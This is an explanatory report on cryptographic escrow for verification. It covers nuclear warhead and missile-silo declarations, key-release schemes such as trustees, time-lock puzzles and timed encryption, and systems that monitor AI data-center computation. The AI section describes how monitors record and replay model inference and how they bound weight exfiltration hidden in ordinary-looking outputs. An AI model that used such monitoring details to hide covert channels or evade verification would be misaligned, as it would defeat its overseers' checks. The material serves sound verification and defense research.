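The other use is to check a limit on the number of warheads without attaching tags to them. If the limit is 1,000, the state hands over 1,000 hashes. Inspectors choose a site, the state opens the entries for that site, and the inspectors count. Any warhead without an entry is over the limit. *Managing Sensitive Information for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Glaser, 2021) illustrates this with a column of unreadable hashes in which only the entries for "Site C" appear in plain text. Doing without tags is an advantage because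 Moon expected both Russia and the United States to refuse them over safety concerns and the risk of revealing weapon designs.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* goes further and requires a new commitment whenever a warhead is moved, repaired or taken apart. Each commitment comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation showing that the hidden record obeys the agreed rules without revealing it. For example, a proof could show that a warhead went only to permitted locations. In tests of a prototype, a computer took about 33 minutes to produce each proof and less than 25 milliseconds to check it.

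The rules have to allow for accidents. In one example, Russia moves a warhead by rail on a route that should take 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. The journey broke the rule, so Russia can't prove that it complied. It marks the record as an exception and opens the part that gives the reason. The United States can then accept the exception or take it to a joint commission.

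These proofs show that the records are consistent, but not that they are true. A fictitious warhead would pass if its recorded journeys took plausible amounts of time. The designers reply that both countries already keep databases of their warheads and need them to be accurate, since an error could lead to a lost or stolen weapon. Maintaining a second, false set of records would be dangerous. This is a good reason to expect the records of declared warheads to be accurate, but a weaker reason to expect every warhead to be declared. Moon said that a separate system for undeclared warheads would be difficult to run because it would have to avoid clashing with the declared one, but acknowledged that his tracking system alone could not rule it out.

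The 2025 design requires a commitment as soon as an event occurs, but in 2022 Moon expected negotiators to agree to updates 30 to 90 days afterward. With a delay that long, a state could move a warhead in secret, wait to see whether anybody noticed, and then decide what to record.

### Missile silos without a treaty partner

All these schemes require a rival to receive the hashes and choose what to open. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes one for a state that wants to prove its restraint when no treaty is in force. China, for instance, has built about 350 new missile silos and filled only about 30, according to estimates the report cites.

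In the paper's scenario, a state with 300 silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. It publishes the locations of all 300. It also writes a secret, numbered list of 200 empty silos, adds a random number to each line, and publishes the hash of every line. Every six months it has to show that one silo from the list is empty.

Nobody would believe the demonstration if the state chose the silo itself, so a public source of random numbers makes the choice. The University of Chile runs a *randomness beacon*, a service that regularly publishes a new 512-bit number based partly on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. The state announces in advance which number it will use. In the example of Patton and Podvig, this is the one from 19:30 UTC on 17 June 2025, the evening before the demonstration. Two line numbers follow from it:

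n₁ = (first 32 bits mod 200) + 1

n₂ = (next 32 bits mod 200) + 1

Here "mod 200" means the remainder after division by 200. The results are 142 and 138. The state opens both lines, which name silos E-15 and D-96, and anybody can check them against the published hashes. The number from the beacon is even, which selects the lower line, so the state must show the next day that D-96 is empty. It could open the silo in a live video, or leave the cover open long enough for commercial satellites to photograph it. A state would be unlikely to expose a real missile to the weather for that long. If somebody distrusts the beacon, an international lottery draw, such as EuroMillions, would also work.

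Patton and Podvig estimate that a crew would need several hours to remove the warheads and several more to remove the missile. They conclude that a day's notice is too short to allow cheating. But both jobs might fit into a day, so giving notice the evening before may be too early, and a few hours' notice would be safer.

Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles. It then has only 150 empty silos to fill 200 lines. If it lists 50 loaded silos as empty, each demonstration has a 25 percent chance of picking one of them, and five demonstrations have a 76 percent chance of picking at least one. But it could instead list 50 of the empty silos twice, and then every silo it had to show would be empty.

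This is why the state opens two lines each time. If the same silo is listed twice, it might turn up in both. Patton and Podvig admit that the chance is small. In this case it is about one in 400 per demonstration, or less than 5 percent over ten years, if the state publishes a new list each time. If the state had to keep the same list for ten years, observers could compare all the opened lines, and the chance would rise to about 80 percent. But then the state could not move its missiles between silos. A better solution might be a zero-knowledge proof that all 200 lines are different.

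The secret numbers would also have to be longer than the ten-digit ones in the example, because a modern graphics card could try every ten-digit number for all 300 silos in minutes.

Silos suit this method because they are large, fixed and visible from space, which would make extra ones hard to hide. Patton and Podvig expect that mobile launchers and submarines would need different and probably more complicated arrangements.

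### Whether any state has used such an escrow

No state is publicly known to have committed itself to an arms control declaration in this way. The closest any government seems to have come is a demonstration funded by the US State Department. On 13 December 2022, Moon's team showed its warhead tracking system to 25 people, including officials from the White House and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The team had invented records for 50 warheads, 25 American and 25 Russian, and prepared 50 sample challenges.

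Russia took no part. Brown notes that the team's only Russian contact at the time was through the Russian Academy of Sciences, and that they had not discussed cryptography. Nobody had yet tried to defeat the system in a simulated attack, which Moon thought would be necessary.

The project began in 2021, when the two governments were planning talks on strategic stability. In her foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), the former US arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller wrote that the war in Ukraine had since made nuclear limits a more distant prospect, though she thought interest in talks could return at any time.

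The UNIDIR scheme needs no negotiations, but in September 2025 it was still a plan. Patton and Podvig outlined a field experiment that would ideally use one of the 50 empty American silos, or any suitable shaft if they could not get a silo.

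## Who can open the escrow, and when

A Prover that has handed over only a hash of its data can still destroy the data or refuse to reveal them. Sealed storage has a similar weakness, as Iran's withheld recordings showed. An escrow therefore needs a release rule that specifies who holds the data, who holds any decryption key, and what happens if the two sides have a dispute. The seven rules below start with those that leave the Prover the most control.

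### Opening in the Prover's order

The simplest rule lets the Prover open its records in whatever order it likes, as in the step-by-step disclosure that Philippe and colleagues proposed for North Korea. If relations break down, the Verifier has only the records opened so far. Early cooperation is only weak evidence that the remaining records are accurate, because the Prover can leave false ones until last.

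### Challenges

The Verifier can prevent this by picking the records itself. For AI models that answer users' questions, Harack and colleagues suggest that the Verifier choose a random sample of the exchanges after the Prover has committed to all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges give the Verifier a 96 percent chance of detecting a Prover that has misreported 0.1 percent of its records. The number of challenges needed does not depend on the total number of records. But 0.1 percent of a billion records is a million false ones. If only one record in a million is false, 3,200 challenges have a 0.3 percent chance of finding a false one, so the Verifier needs some other reason to suspect a particular record.

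If relations break down, though, the Prover can stop answering challenges.

### A delay that shrinks

Harack and colleagues also propose that an agreement could begin with a long disclosure delay and move gradually toward immediate disclosure. This would avoid a sudden shift in power when one side's secrets come out.

Suppose that the delay starts at 12 months and falls by half a month every month. A record made in month m then opens in month 12 + m/2:

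| Record made in month | Delay | Opens in month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 |
| 6 | 9 months | 15 |
| 12 | 6 months | 18 |
| 24 | None | 24 |

Nothing opens in the first year. In the second year, two months of records open every month, until the Verifier has caught up.

The drawback is that the delay is longest at the beginning, when the parties have the least reason to trust each other. Harack and colleagues worry about a lie hidden in an unopened escrow. If the Prover told that lie on the first day, it would stay hidden for a year. In the earlier deterrence example, a threat of punishment could restrain the less patient state only if detection and response together took no more than six months. Every record from the first year would be opened too late to meet that limit.

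Random challenges during the delay would help. So would another of their suggestions, which is to have inspectors from a neutral third party do the checking at first and put their reports into escrow. The Verifier would see the reports after a delay that shrinks over time. The inspectors would be looking for lies from the start, but the Verifier would have to trust them to alert it to any they found.

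A schedule in a treaty is also only a promise, and a Prover that keeps its own records can break it on any release date. The remaining rules give other parties some of the control.

### Keys held by both sides

Data can be encrypted twice, with one key from the Prover and one from the Verifier, so that neither can read it alone. Harack and colleagues describe how this might work for a newly trained AI model. Hardware in the data center encrypts the model with both keys as it leaves the chips. A neutral facility then checks the model without showing it to the Verifier. If the model passes, the Verifier gives its key to the Prover, which can then use the model.

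The Verifier learns only the result of the check, but it has a strong bargaining position. If the results are inconsistent, it can keep its key until the Prover explains them. If the agreement collapses, the Prover presumably never gets the model back and has to train it again.

This pressure works only on data that the Prover wants. A company that has trained a forbidden model would be glad to see the training logs stay locked forever. The hardware must also stop the Prover from keeping a readable copy, because a Prover with a copy loses nothing by walking away. An honest Prover worries that the Verifier could invent doubts to keep a rival's best model out of use.

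### Three trustees out of five

The parties can instead divide a key among outsiders. A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets any three of five trustees rebuild the key, while any two together learn nothing about it.

Suppose that the key is 42. The Prover picks two random numbers, say 17 and 5, and uses them to define a curve:

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

All the arithmetic wraps around at 101, much as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The five trustees receive the values of the curve at x = 1 to 5:

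| Trustee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 37 | 89 | 50 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, and the key is its value at x = 0. For the first three trustees, the formula is

3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 192 − 288 + 37 = −59,

which becomes 42 after adding 101. If only two trustees combine their shares, exactly one curve fits those shares for each possible key from 0 to 100, so they cannot rule out any of them. Real keys are far longer, but the method is the same.

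Splitting the key protects against both early release and loss. Suppose each trustee has a 10 percent chance of leaking its share and a 10 percent chance of losing it, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 10% |
| Two of five needed | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three of five needed | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five needed | 0.05% | 8.1% |

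States are rarely independent of each other. If each side names two trustees and they agree on a fifth, the fifth may decide alone whether the escrow opens. If relations break down, the trustees have to interpret the agreement under pressure from both governments.

The encrypted data must also be stored where the Prover can't delete it, because the key is useless without it. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) suggests leaving the encrypted file in a public place and giving the trustees only shares of the key. For a government, this is much riskier than publishing a hash, because the encrypted file contains all the data, and anyone who copies it today can read it if the key leaks in 20 years.

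### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest and colleagues also looked for a way to delay release without trusting anybody. They proposed locking a file with a puzzle that takes a computer a known amount of time to solve.

A short key that the solver has to guess would not do, because 10,000 computers could divide up the guesses and finish about 10,000 times sooner. The puzzle has to consist of steps that must follow one another. Rivest and colleagues use repeated squaring:

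1. The Prover chooses two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, n.
2. It chooses the delay T in seconds and estimates S, the number of squarings that the solver's computer can do per second. The puzzle will need t = T × S squarings.
3. It encrypts the file with an ordinary key K, picks a random starting number a, and publishes K + a^(2^t), keeping only the remainder after division by n.
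4. It erases p and q.

To find K, the solver squares a, divides by n, and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, for t squarings in total. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers hardly help.

If p = 11, q = 23, a = 2 and t = 10, then n = 253, and the solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and finally 71. The Prover knows p and q, so it can divide the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220 and keep only the remainder, 144. The number 2^144 also leaves 71 when divided by 253. This shortcut saves no work with ten squarings, but with trillions it reduces the Prover's task to a few thousand steps.

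The delay is only as accurate as the estimate of S. If the solver's computer is twice as fast as the Prover expected, the solver can open the file in half the intended time.

It is hard to predict how long a time-lock puzzle will take to solve. Rivest set one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1999 that was supposed to last 35 years. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he explains that he assumed 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, with computers getting 22 percent faster each year until 2012 and 7.5 percent faster each year after that, for a total of about 80 trillion squarings. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished them in April 2019, 15 years early, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*.

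Fabrot's software ran for three years and three months, averaging about 780,000 squarings a second. Rivest's assumptions imply a rate of about 66,000 a second for 2019. A second team solved the puzzle a month after Fabrot. Its specially configured chips took two months, averaging about 15 million squarings a second.

The difference in speed between the two solvers is a serious problem for an arms control escrow. A puzzle set to take Fabrot one year would have lasted less than three weeks on the other team's hardware. If the Prover had instead set the puzzle to last a year on that hardware, Fabrot would have needed almost 20 years. A cautious Prover has to assume that its rival owns the fastest machine anyone could build, so a Verifier without such a machine might wait far longer than the parties intended.

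The delay also begins only when someone starts solving the puzzle. Rivest and colleagues point out that a ten-year puzzle keeps a computer busy for ten years, and that somebody who starts five years late finishes about five years late. They thought puzzles were best suited to delays of less than a month. However, once the Verifier has the puzzle and the encrypted file, the Prover cannot stop the Verifier from opening the file, even if relations break down completely.

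### A delay that starts after a request

*Encapsulated Key Escrow* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1996) combined trustees with puzzles in key escrow for the police. Bellare and Goldwasser feared that a future government could collect everyone's keys from the trustees at once and start mass surveillance.

Shamir suggested giving the custodians only part of each key, so that the police would have to find the rest by trial and error. Bellare and Goldwasser showed that some versions of this idea allow what they called *early recovery*, in which the police work out the missing part in advance and can then read messages as soon as they get the escrowed part.

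Their solution is to put the whole key in a "time capsule", which can be a time-lock puzzle, and divide the capsule among the trustees. Nobody can start solving the puzzle until enough trustees combine their pieces, and the authority must then solve it to get the key.

In an arms control escrow, the delay would give the Prover notice. If the trustees accept a challenge about a missile launcher and the puzzle takes two weeks, the Prover can move the launcher before the Verifier reads where it was. The Verifier can still compare the old position with its satellite pictures. Separate puzzles would also slow down a Verifier that obtained all the escrowed records. With 1,000 records and ten machines, it would need almost four years to open them all. This protects citizens from a police force better than it protects one state from another, since a rich state could buy 1,000 machines and finish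 in two weeks.

### Keys that a public service publishes

Rivest and colleagues also proposed a method that did not depend on the speed of computers. Agents would publish a new secret value every hour, and anyone could have a file locked with a value due to be published on a future date. The agents would not need to store anything for the users.

The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, now offers something similar. It uses software called drand to run a randomness beacon, like the Chilean one in the missile silo proposal. The members hold shares of a secret number s, which none of them knows in full. On quicknet, the network they currently recommend, they jointly sign the number of the current round every three seconds and publish the signature. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) uses the signature for a future round as the key to a file. A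 Prover that wants a file to open in a year chooses the round about 10.5 million ahead.

The mathematics uses points on elliptic curves. Multiplying a known point G by a secret number s is easy, but nobody can feasibly work out s from G and sG. The network's public key is P = sG. A public formula turns the round number into another point, H, and the signature published in that round is sH. The scheme also needs a *pairing*, a function e of two points that obeys

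e(xA, yB) = e(A, B)^(xy).

The Prover picks a random number r, publishes rG with the encrypted file, and uses e(P, H)^r as the key. Once the network publishes its signature sH, anybody can compute e(rG, sH). Both expressions equal e(G, H)^(rs), so the computed value is the key and decrypts the file. Before then, only the Prover knows r and only the network can produce sH.

The network has no record of the file and plays no part in whether it opens. Gailly and colleagues note that after the release date, even the person who encrypted the file cannot prevent others from reading it. A file sealed in peacetime would open on the agreed date even if the parties were then at war. Anyone with a copy could read it, unless the Prover had added a second layer of encryption that only the Verifier could remove.

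The service itself can open files too early or leave them locked. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, enough dishonest members or a powerful quantum computer could open every file early, and if the network closed, the members would delete their shares and files due later would stay locked.

A network called fastnet nearly demonstrated the last danger within months of its launch in March 2023. Because of a minor programming mistake, its signatures did not conform to a new technical standard, so the League voted to replace it with quicknet and shut it down that December. Romailler (2023), in *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`*, warned that nobody could open files timed for after the shutdown. The League could not alert the people affected because it did not know who they were. drand later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move. An escrow sealed on fastnet in 2023 for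 release in 2026 would have become useless.

Early opening was also possible. Between June 2024 and February 2025, a flaw in drand would have let one member send commands in the names of the others. That member could have expelled them one by one, lowered the number of shares needed, and recovered the whole secret key. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, writes that an attack would have been obvious to many people and that nobody carried one out on a major network. The developers had missed the flaw even though they reviewed every line of the new version and had its cryptography audited. They released a fix the day after they received the report.

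States could run their own beacon under a treaty, with operators from both sides and a duty to keep it running until the last file opens. That would reduce the risk of a casual shutdown, but a hostile one would still be possible.

### Proving that the right file is inside

A Prover could also seal a file of random characters. The Verifier would find out on the release date, when the contents failed to match the commitment, but by then the real data might be gone. Rivest and colleagues admit that their scheme with trusted agents has this weakness.

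*Verifiable encryption* lets the Verifier check on receipt that the sealed file contains the committed data, without reading the data. One common method works for a secret number x, such as the key to a longer file. It needs a type of commitment that lets anyone combine the commitments to two numbers into a commitment to their sum.

Suppose x is 7. The Prover picks a random number, say 25, and commits to it. It then seals 25 in one envelope and 7 + 25 = 32 in another. The Verifier chooses one envelope, and the Prover opens it. The Verifier checks 25 against the commitment to the random number, or 32 against the sum of the two commitments. Either number alone reveals nothing about x, because the arithmetic again wraps around at a large number. The other envelope stays sealed until the release date, when anyone can subtract 25 from 32 to get x.

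A Prover that puts a wrong number in one envelope has a 50 percent chance of going undetected, so the parties repeat the procedure with new random numbers. After 40 rounds, the chance that the Prover has cheated in every round without being detected is about one in a trillion, and one round without cheating is enough to recover x.

The Prover still has to show that x unlocks the right file, which requires a zero-knowledge proof or something similar. Such proofs can take a lot of computing when the file is large. Bellare and Goldwasser's trustees can check both things that matter for a key in a time capsule: that the capsule contains the correct key, and that opening it takes no more work than the user claims.

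### The seven rules compared

The last three rows of the table apply when the Verifier has its own copy of the encrypted file and has checked that the contents match the commitment.

| Release rule | Can the Prover withdraw? | Can the Verifier force opening? | Can the data be lost? | Can they open too early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover chooses the order | Yes | No | Yes, if the Prover deletes them | Only through theft from the Prover |
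| Verifier challenges items | Yes, by refusing | No | Yes, if the Prover deletes them | Only through theft from the Prover |
| Shrinking delay, as a treaty promise | Yes, by breaking the promise | No | Yes, if the Prover deletes them | Only through theft from the Prover |
| Keys held by both sides | Yes, but it loses the data too | No | Yes, if either side withholds or loses its key | Only if both keys leak or the hardware fails |
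| Three of five trustees | Only if three trustees agree to block release | Only if three trustees agree to open | Yes, if three shares are lost | Yes, if three trustees collude |
| Time-lock puzzle | No | Yes, by doing the computation | Hardly, as long as a copy exists | Yes, with faster hardware |
| Timed encryption | No | No, but it can open them after the date | Yes, if the service closes | Yes, if enough operators collude or the software is flawed |

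### Withdrawal or guaranteed release

None of the rules gives both the Prover a right to withdraw and the Verifier a guarantee of release. Better cryptography couldn't do so either, because a right to withdraw before the data are opened lets the Prover keep them closed. Appointing trustees only gives the decision to someone else. An agreement could require them to release the records on a fixed date unless the Verifier has attacked the Prover, but they would then have to decide what counts as an attack.

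North Korea would need the right to withdraw, because the escrow appeals to it mainly as a way to keep sites that an enemy could target secret if negotiations fail. A time-lock puzzle would reveal those sites even then. Guaranteed disclosure would harm the Prover much less for records that soon go out of date, such as the positions of mobile launchers. The parties could therefore use timed encryption for those records and leave lasting secrets under the Prover's control, where the Verifier would have to rely on challenges.

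### Treating refusal as a violation

An agreement can let the Prover refuse to open a record but penalize it for refusing. Suppose the penalty for a proven violation, in lost trade and other sanctions, is 10, and the penalty for refusing is 6. A violator will refuse, because the penalty is smaller. To remove this incentive, the penalty for refusal has to be at least as high as the penalty for the violation it might hide.

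The Verifier then gets a clear signal on a known date, even if it never sees the record. But governments may find it harder to agree on sanctions over an unopened file than over a photograph of a secret weapons plant. If the violator expects them to impose only half the penalty for refusal, it again expects to save 5.

A high penalty also falls on honest Provers. A state that expects an attack might lose 30 by revealing where its forces are, so it will refuse and accept the penalty of 10, even though it has complied with everything else. The rule cannot distinguish this state from a violator, because both have good reason to keep the record closed.

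Genuine accidents are easier to handle. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Some of these failures could damage records, so if every missing record counted as a violation, the operator of a large data center might unintentionally break the agreement every week.

Suppose an honest Prover loses 0.1 percent of its records by accident. It will fail about three of 3,200 random challenges on average. If the agreement allows up to eight failures, an honest Prover will exceed the limit less than 1 percent of the time. A Prover that has deleted 0.5 percent of its records will fail about 16 challenges on average and has about a 2 percent chance of staying within the limit.

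This allowance works against large-scale deletion, but a Prover could still delete one incriminating record and blame a broken disk. Keeping two copies in separate places makes that excuse much less believable. If each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of being lost and the losses are independent, an honest Prover will lose both copies of only about one record in a million. The agreement could then treat almost any missing record as a refusal. The Prover can keep both copies itself, so it retains the right to withdraw, subject to the agreed penalty.

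## Escrowed records of AI computation

Computing leaves almost no physical evidence, so an agreement that limits what AI companies compute, and not just how many chips they own, depends on records made while the computing happens. Researchers have designed several systems that would commit a data center to such records and let a Verifier check some of them later. They have tested some of the components, but the complete systems are still proposals.

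### What the records must contain

AI companies use their chips mainly to train models and to run them. *Training* adjusts a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make it up, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to respond to requests is called *inference*.

Harack and colleagues distinguish two records of training. A *training plan* contains the data, code and settings, including the starting weights. A *training transcript* adds snapshots of the weights as they change. Anyone with a complete plan and enough chips could reproduce the model, apart from small differences. For inference, the Verifier needs the requests, the answers, and details of the model and software that produced them.

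Companies and governments have good reasons not to hand over these records. A rival with the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and the training plan contains much of the company's research. Baker and colleagues point out that requests to the model can include medical records or classified intelligence. Most of these secrets stay sensitive for years, so the designs never open the records to the Verifier. The data go into an isolated computer system that outputs only a short result.

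Some rules need much less evidence. To check a cap on the number of chips a country owns, for example, the Verifier doesn't need to know what the chips did. But Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, that totals are too coarse for many rules governments might want. The total computing power that went into a model is little help in determining whether somebody used it for fraud or whether it was on an approved list. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every computation.

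### From weight snapshots to network traffic

Much of this work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a hash of the model weights they hold in memory. The company would keep a transcript of each training run. Inspectors would later collect the hashes from a sample of chips, and the company would have to show which declared run produced those weights.

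This approach has three problems. The first is that repeating a training run may not produce the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a 2024 conference paper, explains that two types of chip can produce different weights from the same data in the same order. An auditor who allows for such differences makes it easier to forge a transcript.

The Verifier also has to trust the chip, because the chip makes the record. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough for this, because individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware several times. Replacing the chips would take years. Finally, a snapshot of the weights can help show how a company trained a model, but not what people later used it for.

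More recent designs use separate devices to record the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. The Verifier later has some of the computations repeated to check whether they account for the traffic. The reasoning is that a secret computation is of little use if its results can't leave the building. The devices supply only raw evidence and do not determine whether the work was allowed. The April 2026 version of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (Cankaya et al., 2026) leaves that question to later checks.

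### One request, from recording to result

Suppose that a user asks an AI model to summarize a contract. In Cankaya's system, the recording takes place while the model is answering:

1. The request enters a monitored group of servers over an optical fiber, and the answer leaves the same way. A glass splitter sends a copy of the light to a *network tap*, a small recording device.
2. The tap divides the traffic into blocks and hashes each one. It can't tell where the request begins or ends, because the same stream carries other customers' requests, file transfers and maintenance commands.
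3. The hashes leave the building over another fiber, where a splitter gives both parties identical copies.
4. The Prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results. This confirms that the tap has sent out nothing except hashes.
5. The Prover stores the traffic and adds an entry to a *manifest*, an index of which hashes belong to which request.

The recording gap is therefore very short. Each party notes when the hashes arrive. The tap does not timestamp them, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden information.

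Weeks later, the Verifier happens to pick this request in a random draw. The check takes place in a *secure evaluation environment*, an isolated group of computers inside the Prover's data center:

1. The Verifier sends its challenge over a link that can carry data in only one direction.
2. The Prover supplies the stored traffic, the manifest entry and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
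3. Three sets of computers, which the Prover, the Verifier and a third party respectively trust, receive the same data. Each set hashes the data and compares the result with the original commitment.
4. Each set runs the model on the request again and compares the new answer with the recorded one.
5. Each set tests whether the work obeyed the rules, for example whether the model was on the approved list.
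6. If the verdicts agree, both parties receive the result. For a permitted request, it might contain only the challenged hashes. For a suspected violation, it could also point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The Verifier never learns what the contract said, or even that the request was about a contract.

The check can also end early. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the Prover fails the challenge. If the model's new answer differs from the recorded one, the parties have to investigate, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also have to investigate if the three verdicts differ, in which case no result leaves the environment.

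Much of the necessary equipment already exists. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic. An AI agreement would need versions that work even if a hostile government tries to defeat them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

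Training is harder to record than inference. A group of a few hundred chips can handle inference on its own, so its outside connections carry mostly requests, answers and files. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so the monitored area would have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample the much faster connections inside it. Runs that span several data centers add another difficulty, and one reader of Cankaya's draft suggested allowing them if every site is monitored and each hash leaving one site matches a hash arriving at another.

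### Why the checking comes later

All of a data center's traffic, including its most valuable secrets, passes through the tap at full speed. The Prover needs to be sure that the tap sends out only hashes, and the Verifier needs to be sure that nobody can reprogram it. Both are easier to confirm if the tap is a very simple device that runs no software.

Deciding whether a request was part of a fraud campaign takes complex software, perhaps including another AI model. This software is hard to inspect and needs frequent updates. Cankaya keeps it away from live traffic, in a small isolated system that handles only a sample of the records. The check can be slow because no customer is waiting for the result.

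Harack and colleagues consider running checks on the Prover's own machines while the model is answering. This would slow the answers and put the Verifier's tests on the Prover's hardware, where the Prover would have a better chance of extracting them and learning how to pass.

Separating the two steps also makes *retroactive screening* possible. Suppose that in March a company disguises forbidden requests well enough to pass every test. In September the Verifier gets better software and runs it on a sample of the March records. To be sure of escaping detection, the company would have had to predict in March what the September software could find.

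The parties would have to agree on what new software may look for. A Prover can reasonably refuse to let the Verifier apply a rule made in September to work done in March. Each new program could also be used to extract secrets, so the Prover has to examine it before it runs, and it must be limited to a few possible answers. Cankaya cites an experimental system in which an AI auditor reads private files but can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle with a system called CIVET, which analyzed radiation measurements from warheads and gave only a yes-or-no result.

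### Repeating a computation

Repeating a computation provides good evidence only if an honest Prover can expect the same answer. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model performs billions of such operations for each *token*, the word or piece of a word it produces at each step, and a tiny difference can occasionally change which token it chooses.

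Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating inference exactly, including deliberate randomness and differences in rounding, and think fairly simple methods can deal with all of them. According to Cankaya, the Prover only has to record the exact model, the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced in software the arithmetic of a model with 4 billion weights, though the program was not built for speed.

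If the match is not exact, the Verifier can still limit how much information someone could have hidden in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out a model's weights inside ordinary-looking responses. The method was tested on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. Cankaya credits it with lowering the limit on hidden information by orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods.

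*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, builds a verification system on this idea. The Verifier's equipment commits to the encrypted traffic, and the Prover must later show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for the results of undeclared work.

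If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a cheater can choose every token freely, each token can carry about 16.6 bits of hidden information (log₂ 100,000), and a 1,000-token answer can carry about 16,600 bits. If repeating the computation leaves only one possible choice for 990 of those tokens and two equally likely choices for the other ten, the answer can carry only 10 bits. The paper describes the protocol and possible attacks, but the prototype is only planned, so there are no measurements yet of how well the whole system works.

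### Where the checks take place

Harack and colleagues propose checking the Prover's data in a separate data center, preferably in a neutral country. The Prover's own data center produces a stream of commitments, and the Prover later sends the encrypted data to the neutral site. The Verifier contributes its tests, which can also stay secret. Both sides inspect and guard the building, and nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. At the end, the system deletes the Prover's data and gives both sides the results.

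A neutral site gives neither government the advantage of controlling the territory, but the Prover has to send its most valuable models abroad. Cankaya does not want confidential data to leave the Prover's building even in encrypted form. But every monitored data center then needs its own evaluation environment, and each one is another place where secrets could leak. These environments could be small, possibly only three racks of servers.

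Baker and colleagues divide control within a single facility. The Verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The Prover controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. The 2026 conference paper offers two similar arrangements, in which either the Prover or the Verifier can repeat the computation in an enclosure that the other controls.

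All these precautions are necessary because neither side can fully trust a complex chip supplied by the other. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any visible parts. Cankaya writes that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

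One of the two approaches Harack and colleagues describe nevertheless relies on *confidential computing*, a security feature of recent AI chips that is supposed to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. This approach would be quick to introduce because many chips already have the feature. But Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

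In Cankaya's alternative, each side trusts only its own computers, and a result is released only if the outputs of both sides' computers match. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones without electronics, such as glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope. The fast chips that repeat the computation are too complex to examine this way, so a simpler computer gives them the inputs but withholds the recorded answer, which a sabotaged chip could otherwise copy to fake a match.

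Some information could still leak. If the Verifier's computer is set up to give a wrong verdict, no result is released, and the Verifier learns one bit from the missing result. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate.

If software can't settle a dispute, Harack and colleagues suggest having human assessors give a one-bit judgment. Because the assessors' memories can't be erased like a computer's, they might have to live and work in isolation for years in the most sensitive cases, although Harack and colleagues think this would usually be unworkable.

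### How many records to check

The formula for random challenges also applies to records that break the rules. If 0.1 percent of the records break them, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

This assumes that the check recognizes a violation whenever it examines one. If it recognizes only half of them, the effect is the same as halving the share of records that break the rules. The table shows the chance of finding at least one violation when 0.1 percent of the records break the rules:

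| Random checks | Every violation recognized | Half recognized | One in ten recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

Rules with clear answers, such as whether a model is on the approved list, belong in the first column. Rules about a request's purpose could fall in any column, and nobody knows how well a test will detect violations that a government has worked hard to disguise. More checks don't help if the test can't detect those violations at all.

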